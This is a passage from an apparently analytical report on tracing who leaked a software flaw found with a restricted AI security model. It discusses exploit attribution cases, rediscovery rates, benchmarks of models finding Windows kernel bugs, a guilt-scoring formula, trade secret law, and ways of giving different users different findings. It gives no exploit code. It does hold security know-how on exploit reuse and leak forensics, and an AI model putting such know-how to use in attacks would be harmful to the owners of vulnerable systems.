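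Kaspersky had by then compared the exploit code. One of Coruna's five iPhone kernel exploits was an updated version of an exploit from Triangulation. The other four used the same framework, and two of them were written after the Triangulation campaign became public. Kaspersky concluded that the same author had made the kernel exploits in both. The shared code is much stronger evidence than the shared flaws, because a programmer could attack the same flaw without building on the same framework. Kaspersky did not name the author.

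Even this comparison could not identify a leaker. Google wrote that it was "unclear" how the kit had spread, though it suspected a market in second-hand exploits. The exploits contained comments in native English, while the program the criminals then installed kept its records in Chinese. These traces are evidence about the developers and the last users, but not necessarily about whoever passed the kit between them, who may not have written any of the code.

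Identifying the author is even less useful when the author is a restricted AI model, because any habits it has will appear in every member's exploits and so can't show which member was the source of the leak. An outsider who gives the tip to a different model will get an exploit with that model's habits instead.

### Exploits rebuilt from captured code

Some groups have rebuilt other people's hacking tools instead of using them unchanged. Two well-studied examples involve the Equation Group, researchers' name for hackers widely believed to work for the US National Security Agency. In April 2017, an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a large collection of Equation Group tools, which researchers could then compare with older attacks.

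In 2019, the security company Symantec made such a comparison and found that Buckeye, a hacking group others had linked to China, was using a version of the Equation Group tool DoublePulsar by March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published it. DoublePulsar is a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker continued access to a computer. Buckeye installed it with its own exploit tool. Buckeye's version had a recognisable DoublePulsar design, but it also worked on newer versions of Windows and had an extra layer of disguise.

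Symantec favored the explanation that Buckeye had recorded the network traffic of an Equation Group attack and built its own version from the recording. It saw less evidence for theft from a server or a leak by an insider. If Symantec was right, there was no leaker, and an investigator who started with a list of everyone given DoublePulsar would have been investigating innocent people.

The same could happen with a restricted model. Suppose Ines's company runs the Tarnpack exploit against one of its own systems in an authorised test, and an intruder is already watching that network. The intruder could learn how the attack works without anyone passing it on. The provider's log would still lead to Ines, because her session produced the exploit.

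In the second example, an exploit was first attributed to a group that had copied it. When Microsoft patched a Windows flaw in March 2017, it attributed the exploit attackers had been using to a Chinese group now usually called APT31. In 2021, Check Point compared this exploit, which it named Jian, with the tools published by the Shadow Brokers. Jian closely matched EpMe, an Equation Group exploit from 2013 or earlier for the same flaw. Check Point concluded that APT31 had obtained EpMe's files and made its own version in 2014. Until then, the public attribution had been based on who was using the exploit and had missed its original designer.

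Check Point could not establish how APT31 got the files. The group might have captured them during an attack on a Chinese target, found them on another network it was watching, or taken them from the Equation Group's own systems. The similarities between Jian and EpMe fit all three explanations equally well.

Jian and Buckeye's backdoor are therefore imperfect models for a knowledge leak. Researchers could recognise the original design because the people who rebuilt the tools had apparently captured the originals, or at least their traffic, and copied more of the design than they needed to exploit the flaw. Someone who hears only that Tarnpack trusts a length in its header has no design to copy. The table compares the cases by the evidence that survived.

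| Case | What leaked | Surviving evidence | Who was identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPP, 2012 | A copied proof of concept | The discoverer's packet, a compile date and a Microsoft case number | The code pointed to Microsoft or a partner; Microsoft named DPTech without publishing how it knew |
| MAPP, 2021 | Possibly a proof of concept | Reported similarities in code, and timing | No partner publicly |
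| MAPP, 2025 | Possibly an early notice | Timing and the attackers' location | No partner by late July 2025 |
| Trenchant | Exploits without identifying information | A recognisable component, then payments, contracts and emails | The component pointed to Trenchant; Williams confessed when agents showed him evidence of the sales |
| Coruna | A complete exploit kit | A shared framework and internal names | An unnamed author, but no leaker |
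| Buckeye | A backdoor, probably rebuilt from captured traffic | The backdoor's design | The Equation Group as its origin, but no leaker |
| Jian | An exploit, rebuilt from captured files | A close match with EpMe | The Equation Group as its designer, but no leaker |

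## Independent discovery of the same vulnerability

Any of the security firms suspected in the SharePoint case could have said that somebody else had found the flaw. Ines could say the same about Tarnpack, since anyone can read its code. If only knowledge leaked, the provider has no copied text or code to challenge her with.

How believable her answer is depends on how likely a single search of Tarnpack is to find the unchecked length, and on how many outsiders are searching. If p is the chance for one search and n outsiders search separately, the probability that at least one of them finds the flaw is:

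1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, the probability that at least one outsider finds the flaw is 5% for one outsider, 40% for ten and 87% for forty. So if enough people look, someone can find a flaw that nearly everyone misses. AI models raise both p and the number of people searching. People who could never have searched a C library by hand can now have a model do it, and if they use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws. Most published research on rediscovery dates from when searching took rare skill, so its figures are mainly useful as a baseline.

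### Estimates from before AI models

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, uses data on more than 200 exploits from a private group, covering 2002 to 2016. Each exploit used a flaw that had no public patch when the group found it. Outsiders later found and made public about 40% of these flaws over the full 14 years.

An organisation that keeps exploits would regularly throw out the ones that had become public, so Ablon and Bogart also divided the data into shorter periods and removed the known flaws after each. Outsiders found and published 5.76% of the flaws that were still secret in the median year, and 0.87% in the median 90-day period. The rates varied widely between periods.

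The same data give a higher figure for a newly discovered flaw. In a separate calculation with 127 of the exploits, Ablon and Bogart estimated that a quarter become public within about a year and a half. Their model assumes a constant risk and an average life of 6.9 years, which implies that about 13% become public in the first year, 3.5% in the first 90 days and 0.4% in the first nine days. The figure is higher partly because this calculation leaves out exploits for software that nobody maintains any more, whose flaws may never be fixed. Even at the higher rate, an outsider would have been very unlikely to find the Tarnpack flaw by chance within nine days.

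*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more rediscovery in developers' own records. It covered more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system, and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Overall, 12.7% had a second, independent finder. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, but only two of the 57 OpenSSL flaws had a second finder.

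The second finder often came soon after the first. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries happened within a month of the first report. In February 2011, for example, an outside researcher and a Microsoft employee reported the same Chrome flaw eleven days apart.

These are revised figures. The original version of July 2017 gave rates of 15% to 20%, which The Hill reported in *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Later that month, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes in *What You See Is What You Get*. Some apparent rediscoveries in Chrome were duplicates that Google's automatic testing system had created, or repeated reports by one person. Removing such cases lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points.

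Herr and colleagues kept cases in which Google's testing system and an outsider had found the same flaw. They argued that two parties who use the same tool can still discover a flaw independently. Two customers who run the same AI model on Tarnpack can likewise find the same flaw without either leaking anything to the other.

The two studies counted different things, which probably explains much of the gap between them:

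| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First finder | One private group that built exploits | Anyone who reported a flaw to its developer, or the developer's own staff |
| What counts as rediscovery | An outsider finds the flaw and it becomes public | Another party finds or reports it before it becomes public |
| Material | More than 200 exploits for many kinds of software | More than 2,600 flaws in four products |
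| Result | 5.76% in the median year | 12.7% |

The private group and the public researchers may have searched different places with different methods, which would keep the overlap low. The people in the Herr data reported flaws in the same few products, often for the same rewards. Herr and colleagues' study is also closer to the Tarnpack case because it covers the period between the first report and the public announcement, roughly the embargo.

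Neither study can count people who find a flaw and secretly use it, and the outsider in a leak investigation may be one of them. Herr and colleagues report that attackers had already found and used one of five serious flaws in the tools that the Shadow Brokers published, but warn against reading much into five cases.

Ablon and Bogart also anticipated the effect of AI models when they suggested that even deeply buried flaws could have a high rate of rediscovery if many researchers used the same techniques.

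### Duplicate reports in 2026

In April 2026, open-source maintainers on the public mailing list oss-security debated whether embargoes still made sense. Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was tempted to assume others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. Jacob Bachmeyer agreed, arguing that a model would give a similar result to anyone who asked a similar question. Clemens Lang added that several groups using models had independently reported the same flaw while it was under embargo.

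Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that Linux kernel maintainers were also seeing different groups report the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. Willy Tarreau, another kernel developer, has said that duplicate reports reach the kernel's security list daily. In May, Douglas Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security flaws in Samba, which lets other systems share files with Windows computers, were being reported more than once. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, gives a similar estimate of about 30%.

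ROI AI (2026), a company writing to the list from its sales address, disagreed, saying it had seen "little evidence" of duplicates. It had reported about a dozen flaws to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. If a third of flaws were reported twice, a quarter of all reports would be repeats, and twelve reports in a row would include no repeats only about 3% of the time. So the project may get fewer duplicates than Samba does, or its maintainers may not have finished checking.

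These are maintainers' impressions of the reports they receive, not measured rates of rediscovery. Bagnall gave no period for his estimate of one third, so it can't be compared with a yearly rate. People also search Samba and the Linux kernel harder than most software, so a library that few people examine would get fewer duplicates. Some of the duplicates may not be independent, since one reporter may have heard about the flaw from another. A maintainer who receives two reports in the same week would find it hard to tell whether this had happened.

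Kroah-Hartman's remark is the most useful to Ines because it describes a period even shorter than the nine days in the Tarnpack case. If maintainers of a popular project regularly see separate groups find the same flaw within days of each other, an investigator can no longer treat a short gap as strong evidence of a leak.

### How much the models' findings overlap

Better measurements come from running several models on the same code. The models have to search unaided, which rules out file-level tests such as *HoF-Bench*.

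*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had ten models search 20 open-source projects as they stood at the start of 2025, and compared the results with 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. Most were ordinary errors, such as wrong arithmetic or a missing case, and the benchmark doesn't select for security flaws. The projects are written in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, which largely prevent memory corruption, so the benchmark has no equivalent of the Tarnpack flaw. It is still useful for studying how much different searches overlap.

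Even a single model doesn't find the same bugs every time. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 five times. On average, 57% of the findings in one Luna run also appeared in another, compared with 63% for Muse Spark. A second customer who repeated Ines's search with the same model might therefore miss around 40% of what she found.

The 40% is not a random selection. Paina and colleagues used nine of the Luna runs to measure how easy each known bug was to find. Another model had a 5% chance of finding a bug that none of the nine runs had found, and an 87% chance of finding one that all nine had found. Choosing bugs at random within each type would have given 12% to 17% however often Luna had found them, so the same bugs are evidently easy for different models to find.

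An invented example shows why this matters for a suspect. Suppose Tarnpack contains ten flaws, and any search has a 90% chance of finding the easy one and a 5% chance of finding each of the nine hard ones. On average, a search finds only about 14% of the flaws, but a second search will repeat about 62% of what the first one found, because the easy flaw makes up most of the findings. Neither average helps much if an investigator is asking about a particular flaw. The chance that a second search finds the same flaw is 90% if the leak concerned the easy one and 5% if it concerned a hard one.

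Models also tend to find the same bugs as one another more than the bugs people find. For the typical type of bug, Luna's runs overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the bugs that maintainers fixed. An outsider using a model is therefore more likely than one reading the code by hand to find what Ines's model found. For the same reason, rediscovery rates from 2017 are a poor guide to how often others will rediscover a flaw that a model has found.

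Separate users' findings probably overlap less than those in this experiment. Paina and colleagues split each project into small groups of files and gave every model the same groups and the same background document. When they instead gave a model one basic prompt for a whole project, it reported fewer than 100 bugs across all 20 projects. Two people with their own prompts and tools would direct their models to different parts of the code, at least until many people start using the same scanner.

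### Security flaws in the Windows kernel

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap for vulnerabilities. They gave seven models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, twelve parts of the Windows kernel. Each model had one long session on each part, without source code, internet access or hints about where to look. A finding counted only if the model wrote a proof of concept that crashed the system.

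The models searched a December 2025 version of Windows, and Kim and colleagues then tried the same proofs of concept on the September 2026 version. The models made 248 findings, counting a flaw once for each model that found it, and 110 of them still caused a crash in the later version. Those 110 findings came from 70 different flaws, only 16 of which were found by more than one model.

A suspect's defence of independent discovery may be stronger than the count of flaws suggests. Only 16 of the 70 flaws had more than one finder, but those 16 account for 56 of the 110 findings. If someone picked one of the 110 findings at random, the chance that at least one of the other six models had also found the flaw would be about half. That is the relevant figure for a user who already has a finding and wants to know whether anyone else has it.

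For 77 of the 110 findings, another model had already opened the faulty function by the same stage of its session and never reported a flaw in it. GLM 5.3 found one flaw after about 600,000 tokens of work, while all six other models had opened the function containing it within their first 58,000 tokens and missed it. A log showing that a bank's session opened Tarnpack's header routine therefore doesn't prove that the bank knew about the unchecked length.

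Running only one session per model may understate the overlap, because a second session would find some flaws that the first missed. More sessions still would not find every rare flaw. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol many more times with different analysis tools and found 76 further flaws, 58 of which appeared in only one run.

The 70 flaws are also an unusual sample, because they are the ones that Microsoft's updates had not stopped by September. The fixed flaws give Ines a much better argument. Kim and colleagues put 64 of the 248 findings in the two most serious classes, where an attacker might run code on the machine or gain greater control of it. Microsoft had repaired the same defect within the nine months in 48 of those cases, or three quarters, so somebody else had evidently found those flaws too.

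That is far above any rate from 2017, but there are reasons for caution. A flaw that several models found counts several times among the 64. The models may also have read about some of the fixes during training, although Kim and colleagues estimate that this could affect at most 27 of the 248 findings. Of 70 findings that could only crash the machine, 50 still worked in September. Microsoft may have known about some of them and given them a low priority, so a flaw that remains unfixed may still have been found by someone else.

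The overlap also depends on which reports are judged to describe the same flaw. GPT-6 Sol made most of these decisions, and people corrected a few. It merged two reports if one minimal fix would resolve both. In a test with ten known flaws, it recognised all 48 descriptions of them, even where the crashes looked different. Kim and colleagues did not test whether it would wrongly merge separate flaws with similar crashes. Such errors would exaggerate the overlap.

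### When the defence is strong

Independent discovery is most believable when models can easily find the flaw and many people examine the software. The provider can check how easy the flaw is to find by repeating the search. It would choose several models that outsiders could have used and give them the version of Tarnpack that was public at the time, with no hint about the headers. If nearly every run reported the unchecked length, independent discovery would be a strong defence even without evidence that a particular person had also found the flaw.

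Failing to find the flaw again proves much less. If 30 runs all miss it, the chance of finding it in a single run could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 10%, at least one of forty outsiders searching separately would almost certainly find it. The provider would need about 2,300 runs without a success to be reasonably sure that the chance of any of the forty finding it was below 5%. A few dozen runs can therefore support Ines's defence, but ruling it out could take thousands. The runs must also resemble what outsiders actually do, since a better prompt or scanner could raise the chance considerably.

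The number of people searching matters as much as the difficulty. Anyone can download a popular open-source library, but few outsiders can examine the private control software at Ines's power company, so independent discovery would be a weak explanation if one of its flaws leaked. A suspect's claim of independent discovery is weakest when the flaw is hard to find and the program is obscure, because both p and n are small.

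Timing is harder to judge because discoveries often come in clusters. Ablon and Bogart learned from researchers that once someone publishes a flaw in one part of a program, others rush to search the same code. If Tarnpack's maintainers had fixed another header bug the week before, two strangers might both have searched the header code and found the unchecked length within days of each other. The release of a stronger model could also send many people back to the same libraries. An investigator should look for such a trigger before treating close dates as evidence of a leak. If there was none, two discoveries in the same week are harder to attribute to chance, particularly if the flaw is difficult to find and had been in the code for years.

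A combination of flaws can weaken the defence. If a search has an independent 30% chance of finding each of three flaws, it will find all three less than 3% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because someone who searches thoroughly enough to find one hard flaw may well find others.

Shared mistakes may be better evidence of a leak than shared facts. Bagnall thought that the invalid reports Samba received were "all invalid in their own ways", unlike the valid ones. Suppose the model wrongly told Ines that the flaw affected only archives over four gigabytes, and the outsider repeated this. Anyone who studied the code could correctly describe the unchecked length, but an independent finder would have no obvious reason to make the same error. But models share some mistakes, such as the false alarms in Fort's FreeBSD test, so the provider should check whether other models make the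 four-gigabyte error before relying on it.

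## How strong the case against one user can be

An investigator of the Tarnpack leak may have a list of people who knew about the unchecked length and a rough idea of how easily a stranger could have found it. Judging how likely it is that Ines passed it on requires both. In *Data Leakage Detection* (2011), Panagiotis Papadimitriou and Hector Garcia-Molina published a formula that combines them. They designed it for a company that gives its records to several partners and later finds that some of the records have leaked, but the method also works for software flaws.

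### The guilt model

The formula needs two numbers for each leaked item. The first, p, is the chance that the outsider obtained the item without a leak, and |V| is the number of people in its recipient set. The chance that a recipient leaked the item is then 1 − p. Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina divide this equally among the recipients, so each has a chance of (1 − p)/|V| of being the source. For someone who held several of the leaked items, the probability of having leaked at least one is:

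P(user i leaked) = 1 − ∏(1 − (1 − p)/|V|)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying together the brackets for all the leaked items that user i held.

Five people knew about the Tarnpack flaw: Ines, her two colleagues and the two maintainers. If p is 0.05, each of them scores 0.19, and the remaining 0.05 is the chance that none of them leaked it. An investigator who looked only at the provider's log would see one account, leave out the other four people, set |V| to 1 and give Ines a score of 0.95.

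If a mark unique to one user survives in the leaked file, |V| is 1, because only one account received that copy. The value of p is also nearly 0, because an outsider would hardly ever produce the same mark by chance. A single marked file therefore gives the account a score close to 1. When only knowledge leaks, |V| again counts everyone who learned of the flaw, and p is again the chance that the outsider found it independently.

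Several leaks can make up for some of this loss. Suppose an outsider knows three flaws, and one person had received all of them. The formula gives that person these scores:

| Recipients of each flaw | p for each flaw | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 1, with fully correlated rediscoveries | 0.68 | 0.32 |

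If the same 50 people received all three flaws, each scores 0.06 and no one stands out. If each flaw went to five people and the three groups share only one person, that person scores 0.47, and someone who received just one flaw scores 0.19. If one person was the sole recipient of all three flaws, their score depends only on p. In the last row, the outsider has a scanner that finds either all three flaws or none, so the three discoveries count as one item.

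These values of p are illustrative. The lowest is close to the yearly rediscovery rate that Ablon and Bogart found, 0.33 matches Bagnall's guess about duplicate reports in Samba, and 0.68 represents a flaw that is easy to find. No one has published a figure for the chance that a particular attacker will find a particular flaw in a particular period.

*Collusion-Resilient Probabilistic Fingerprinting Scheme for Correlated Data* (2020) adapts the formula to data that differs slightly between recipients. It leaves out p and names the recipient with the highest score as the source. That rule would be dangerous for a knowledge leak, because someone always has the highest score, even if that score is only 0.06. The paper also tests a simpler method that measures how closely each recipient's data resembles the leaked data. Unlike the formula, this method doesn't account for how many people held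 each item, so a flaw known to 50 members would count as much against Ines as one that only she knew.

### Timing and the chance of a leak

In the formula, p is the chance that an outsider who already has an item got it without a leak. Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina suggest estimating p by having someone with about the same skills and resources as the outsider try to find a sample of the items. If that person finds 90 out of 100 email addresses, they estimate p as 0.9. A provider could do something similar by having models search Tarnpack again. But this measures how often such a person can find an item, and p also depends on how likely a leak was to begin with.

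Suppose there was a 1% chance that the Tarnpack flaw would leak within nine days. Ablon and Bogart's figures imply a chance of about 0.4% that outsiders would find and publish it in that time. Independent discovery would then explain 0.4 of every 1.4 cases, so p is 0.29 and a leak is more likely. If AI models have raised the chance of discovery to 5%, it explains five cases in six, so p is 0.83 and independent discovery is more likely.

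Dates are more useful for ruling out particular explanations, as with the SharePoint attacks that began before the patch. A long embargo gives outsiders more time to find a flaw themselves, so an outsider who shows knowledge of it on day 80 is weaker evidence of a leak than one who does so on day two, unless the chance of a leak has grown as fast as the chance of independent discovery.

Courts use timing in a similar way. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, reports that China's Supreme People's Court now examines whether defendants could have developed a product as quickly as they say. In one case, the plaintiff had needed 19 months and a substantial staff, so a rival who claimed to have done the same work in a few weeks would have been hard to believe. Investigators can no longer rely on a similar minimum time for writing exploits, because models can now write some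 within hours. A working exploit that appears soon after Ines's session could therefore be a stranger's own work.

### Shared choices in an exploit

Similarities between two exploits count as evidence only where the flaw leaves the programmer a choice. Suppose Ines's exploit and the outsider's both include an unnecessary step, use the same arbitrary value and carry out two interchangeable operations in the same order. If independent programmers would make each choice one time in five, and the choices are unrelated, one in 125 would make all three.

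That estimate fails if both exploits came from similar AI models. If such a model makes each of the three choices four times in five, about half of the independently written exploits will contain all three. The investigator should therefore have other models write exploits for the same flaw before calling a choice unusual. Even a rare set of choices only suggests that the outsider's exploit derives from Ines's and doesn't show who passed it on.

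### Repeated leaks

In June 2022, a customer of HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for people who report software flaws, received a report from outside the platform. According to The Stack, it looked at first like a "collision", HackerOne's term for two researchers finding the same flaw. Collisions are common, but the customer doubted this was one. Franceschi-Bicchierai writes in *Bug Bounty Platform's Employee Abused Internal Access to Steal Bounties* that the report closely resembled an existing one and used intimidating language.

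The sender, who used the name "rzlr", had contacted seven customers. HackerOne's access logs showed that only one employee had opened all the original reports that those customers suspected had been copied. This employee's job was to assess incoming reports, so opening any one of them was normal. Malwarebytes' *HackerOne insider fired for trying to claim other people’s bounties* (2022) reports that HackerOne then linked the employee to the false account by following the payments. Network traffic provided further evidence of the link, according to Hackread's *HackerOne Fires Employee for Stealing Bug Reports*.

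The employee had copied other people's reports, but comparing access logs would have worked just as well if rzlr had described every flaw in new words. The provider of a restricted model could similarly look for an account that had received information about every flaw that one outsider knew.

The guilt model probably gives this kind of evidence too little weight. It assumes the source of each flaw is independent of the others, although someone who leaks one flaw is more likely to leak another. In the example of three flaws with five recipients each and one person in common, suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of being a leaker who tells the outsider everything, and the outsider has a separate 5% chance of finding each flaw unaided. If the outsider knows all three, the probability that the common recipient leaked them is about 94%, because every other explanation requires a separate leak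 or discovery for each flaw. On the same assumptions, p is about 0.52 for each flaw, and the formula would give the common recipient a score of only 0.26.

But the 94% depends heavily on the outsider having to find each of the three flaws separately. If the outsider instead has a 5% chance of finding all three together, for example by running a good scanner over one library, the probability drops to 17%. Leaks involving unrelated programs and different kinds of flaw are therefore much stronger evidence than three memory errors in Tarnpack. The investigator also has to count every flaw the outsider is known to have, including any that Ines did not receive, because leaving those out would make the case against her look stronger than it is.

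A leaker might also hold back flaws that few others know, so the absence of rare flaws from a leak doesn't clear anyone. Suppose a member has passed on three flaws with 50 recipients each, for a score of 0.06. Adding a fourth flaw that only this member received would raise the score to 0.69, even if p for that flaw is 0.33.

*AuditShare* (2019) describes a system that gives each recipient a different selection of fake records, some of which nobody else has. With three recipients and 20,000 fake records, the chance that someone who leaks just 100 will include no unique ones is below three in ten trillion. This calculation assumes that the leaker can't tell which records are unique. A user of a cyber model can often tell which flaws are rare, since few outsiders will know about a flaw in her company's private software, while many people may find one in a popular library.

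The number of leaked items also matters. The probability in *AuditShare* implies that about a quarter of each recipient's records are unique. At that rate, a leaker who passed on three records at random would include a unique one 58% of the time. Someone who sells flaws may still include rare ones, because a buyer will probably pay more for a flaw that nobody else knows.

### What copyright and trade secret law cover

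Copyright is most useful against exact and edited copies. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression* explains that copyright covers an author's expression but not the underlying facts, methods or discoveries. An outsider who writes a new exploit after hearing about the unchecked length has copied no expression. American copyright also requires a human author, so a report written entirely by a model may have no copyright owner.

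Trade secret law fits knowledge leaks better. The federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *18 USC 1839*, includes technical information of every kind, "whether tangible or intangible". Under the Ninth Circuit's criminal jury instruction *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, even information an employee has memorised can qualify, but general skills acquired at work cannot. What Ines remembers about Tarnpack could therefore be a trade secret, but not the habit of checking lengths in headers.

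The information must also be secret and have economic value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Trenchant's stolen exploit components were a relatively clear case. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* calls them the company's trade secrets, and Williams pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide whether they qualified.

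A flaw in Tarnpack would be harder to protect as a trade secret. Information does not count as secret if others can readily work it out by proper means, and the accused could point to any cheap model that finds the unchecked length. If members may share their findings freely, the owner will also struggle to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the flaw secret. It isn't obvious who the owner would be, since the model belongs to the provider, Ines's company requested the search and Tarnpack's code is public.

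The law also expressly permits independent discovery. The U.S. Code (2021) lists theft, bribery and breaking a duty of secrecy among the "improper means" of obtaining a secret, and excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2025* (2025) contrasts this with patent law, under which someone can be liable for an invention they made on their own. If the outsider found the unchecked length without help, the provider has no trade secret claim, however closely the finding matches Ines's.

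### Access and similarity

Trade secret cases often lack direct evidence of copying. American courts let a plaintiff rely on the defendant's access to the secret and on similarities between the secret and the defendant's product, according to a ruling quoted in Rieders Travis' *Trade Secrets Misappropriation Unfair Competition Damages*. In Allergan's case against its competitor Revance over Botox, the court found that access and similarity together were enough to support an inference of misappropriation, according to Proskauer's *Court Finds Access to Botox Trade Secrets and Similarity of Competitor Product* (2024). Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* describes a similar ruling by another federal court, in which access followed by competing use was enough. Both rulings concerned what a plaintiff must allege for a case to go ahead, which is much less than it must prove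 at trial.

Similarity is weak evidence against someone who had no access to the secret. Crowell & Moring's *Bunch O Balloons Trade Secret Dispute Results in Bunch O Appeals* (2021) describes a case in which an investment company accused an inventor, Malone, of stealing a device for filling water balloons. Malone had worked at the same company as the device's designer, Harter, who had given their employer a design similar to Malone's. The court found no evidence that Malone knew Harter's secrets, so the similarity between the designs did not count against him. An engineer who only worked down the corridor from Ines could make the same argument.

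In these cases, the defendant was accused of receiving the secret. The Tarnpack case has an extra gap because the log shows that Ines had access and the outsider's exploit shows similarity, but neither connects her to the outsider. Access and similarity are equally good evidence against her two colleagues and the maintainers. A court would need evidence of contact, or a reason to exclude the others, before it could infer that Ines was the source.

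The outsider is in a different position, because writing new code doesn't necessarily avoid liability. When the software company Wellogix sued the consultancy Accenture, an appeals court held that relying on a secret to speed up one's own development can count as using it, the National Law Review reports. The evidence included an Accenture document with the instruction to "use Wellogix content". A reimplementation of Ines's exploit could also count as use if the outsider knew that the tip broke a duty of secrecy. The National Law Review's *Inferring Trade Secret Use Based on Potential Harm* describes a case involving two software companies in which the court noted that possession alone doesn't prove use.

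Independent development is a complete defence, and Finnegan, a law firm, points out that the defendant normally controls the evidence for it. A company can show how it did the work with its own dated documents, but Ines can't, because the independent finder would be a stranger whose files she has never seen. The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal to her. In the ruling quoted by Rieders Travis, the plaintiff has to disprove independent development once the defendant raises it. In China, by contrast, access and similarity can shift the burden to the defendant, according to Chambers. That shift may be reasonable for a company with its own laboratory records, but it would be very hard on someone in Ines's position.

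In criminal cases, the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses* advises prosecutors to establish how the defendant obtained the secret, partly to defeat a claim of reverse engineering. It adds that arguing someone could have discovered the secret lawfully is not a defense. So if the FBI had a message in which Ines described the flaw to the outsider, she could not defend herself by pointing out that nine out of ten models also find it. Without such a message, that would be one of her best arguments, because it makes it more likely that the outsider found the flaw alone.

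The provider may prefer to rely on its contract. If Ines's company promised to keep certain findings confidential, the provider doesn't have to show that they were trade secrets. Microsoft removed DPTech from its programme for breaching a non-disclosure agreement. But a contract claim still requires evidence that the company broke the promise, and it will fail if the terms allowed the company to share the finding.

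### Evidence to suspend access, evidence for a court

A provider can reasonably suspend an account on weaker evidence than a court would need, because it has to act quickly and can restore access later. HackerOne identified an employee as the likely suspect within 11 hours of a customer's detailed complaint and cut off the employee's access within 24. The Stack's timeline shows that the company interviewed the employee the next day, took the laptop for analysis three days after that, and dismissed the employee on 30 June, eight days after the complaint. It also ruled out other insiders, a break-in to its own systems, and compromised researcher or customer accounts. Even then, it had not decided whether to refer the case to prosecutors.

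A suspension can still do harm. Suppose five organisations received a leaked flaw and p is 0.05. Suspending all five would cut off the source in 95% of cases, but if there was only one source, at least four innocent organisations would lose a tool they use to defend themselves. That might be justified for a day or two if someone is using the flaw to attack hospitals, but it would be hard to justify for a month on the same evidence.

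The standard should be higher when a person's job is at stake. Trenchant dismissed a developer for what prosecutors say was Williams's conduct, Zero Day reports. The company could have suspended the developer's access while someone other than Williams checked the logs, which would have protected the exploits without treating the suspicion as established. A provider that gives an employer a name should also explain how many others had the same knowledge, or the employer may mistake a score of 0.47 for a finding of guilt.

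In an ordinary American civil case, the plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which courts don't define as a number. Among the scores for the three flaws, 0.47 falls short of the civil standard and 0.69 exceeds it. But even if the assumptions behind a score of 0.69 were exactly right, about three in ten people accused at that score would be innocent. At 0.96, about one in 25 would be, which is still a lot if the penalty is prison.

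No court should treat these scores as probabilities of guilt. A lawyer for Ines could ask where p came from, why all five recipients were assumed equally likely to leak, and whether anyone else had heard about the flaw. Changing only the assumptions about rediscovery can move the score for a sole recipient of three flaws from 0.96 to 0.32, and the provider would have no published measurement to show which assumptions are right. The formula is more useful earlier, for deciding whom to investigate first and working out which facts would change the score most.

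In the cases against Williams and rzlr, the decisive evidence was payments and communications that connected a person to the outside recipient. While Ines's account is suspended, the provider should therefore preserve its logs before they are due to be deleted, ask her company for its records, and find out who else received the report. If nothing connects her to the outsider and the other four recipients of the report remain equally plausible sources of the leak, the provider has no good reason to keep her suspended.

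## Changing what each user is told

The case against Ines is weak mainly because five people knew the same thing. A provider can't watermark an idea, but it can decide which flaws each user hears about, in how much detail and when. These choices affect what an outsider could have learned from each user, so they can leave a trace even when nobody copies any text. They also keep information from people who need it to protect themselves.

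### Different flaws for different users

Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina also used their guilt formula before any leak, to decide which records each partner should get. Two partners with nearly identical records are hard to tell apart after a leak, so the company should keep the overlap small. Its freedom to do so depends on what the partners request. In the paper's example, an agency running a survey needs any 1,000 customers, and the company can choose which ones. An agency that handles billing for California needs every customer there, so the company can't choose which records to send.

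Ines's request was like the billing agency's. She asked about Tarnpack, and flaws in another library would not have helped her. The provider has more freedom with flaws it finds itself, as Anthropic does when it scans open-source software.

If the provider tells four members about six such flaws in programs they all use, and one member leaks three of them, the guilt formula gives all four the same score, 0.56 when p is 0.05. The provider could instead tell a different pair of members about each flaw, since four members form six pairs. Each member then knows three flaws, and a different one of the other members also knows each of them. If one member leaks all three flaws they know, that member scores 0.86 and the others each score 0.48.

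This leaves each member exposed to three flaws the provider could have warned it about. The maintainers also have to know about the flaws, and counting the maintainers as possible sources would lower all these scores.

With 5,000 members, the provider might tell a random half of them about each flaw. One leaked flaw would then leave about 2,500 suspects, and six flaws leaked by the same source would leave about 78. Each variation in wording also halves the list, but a single report can contain many variations. Withholding flaws requires another leaked flaw for each halving, and it leaves 2,500 members without a warning about each flaw.

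The differences between members may not last either. Glasswing partners may share their findings, and a member could run the model on the same program and find the flaw that the provider had withheld. To prevent this, the provider would have to make the model hide flaws from the people using it to look for them, which a hospital seems unlikely to accept.

### False findings and false details

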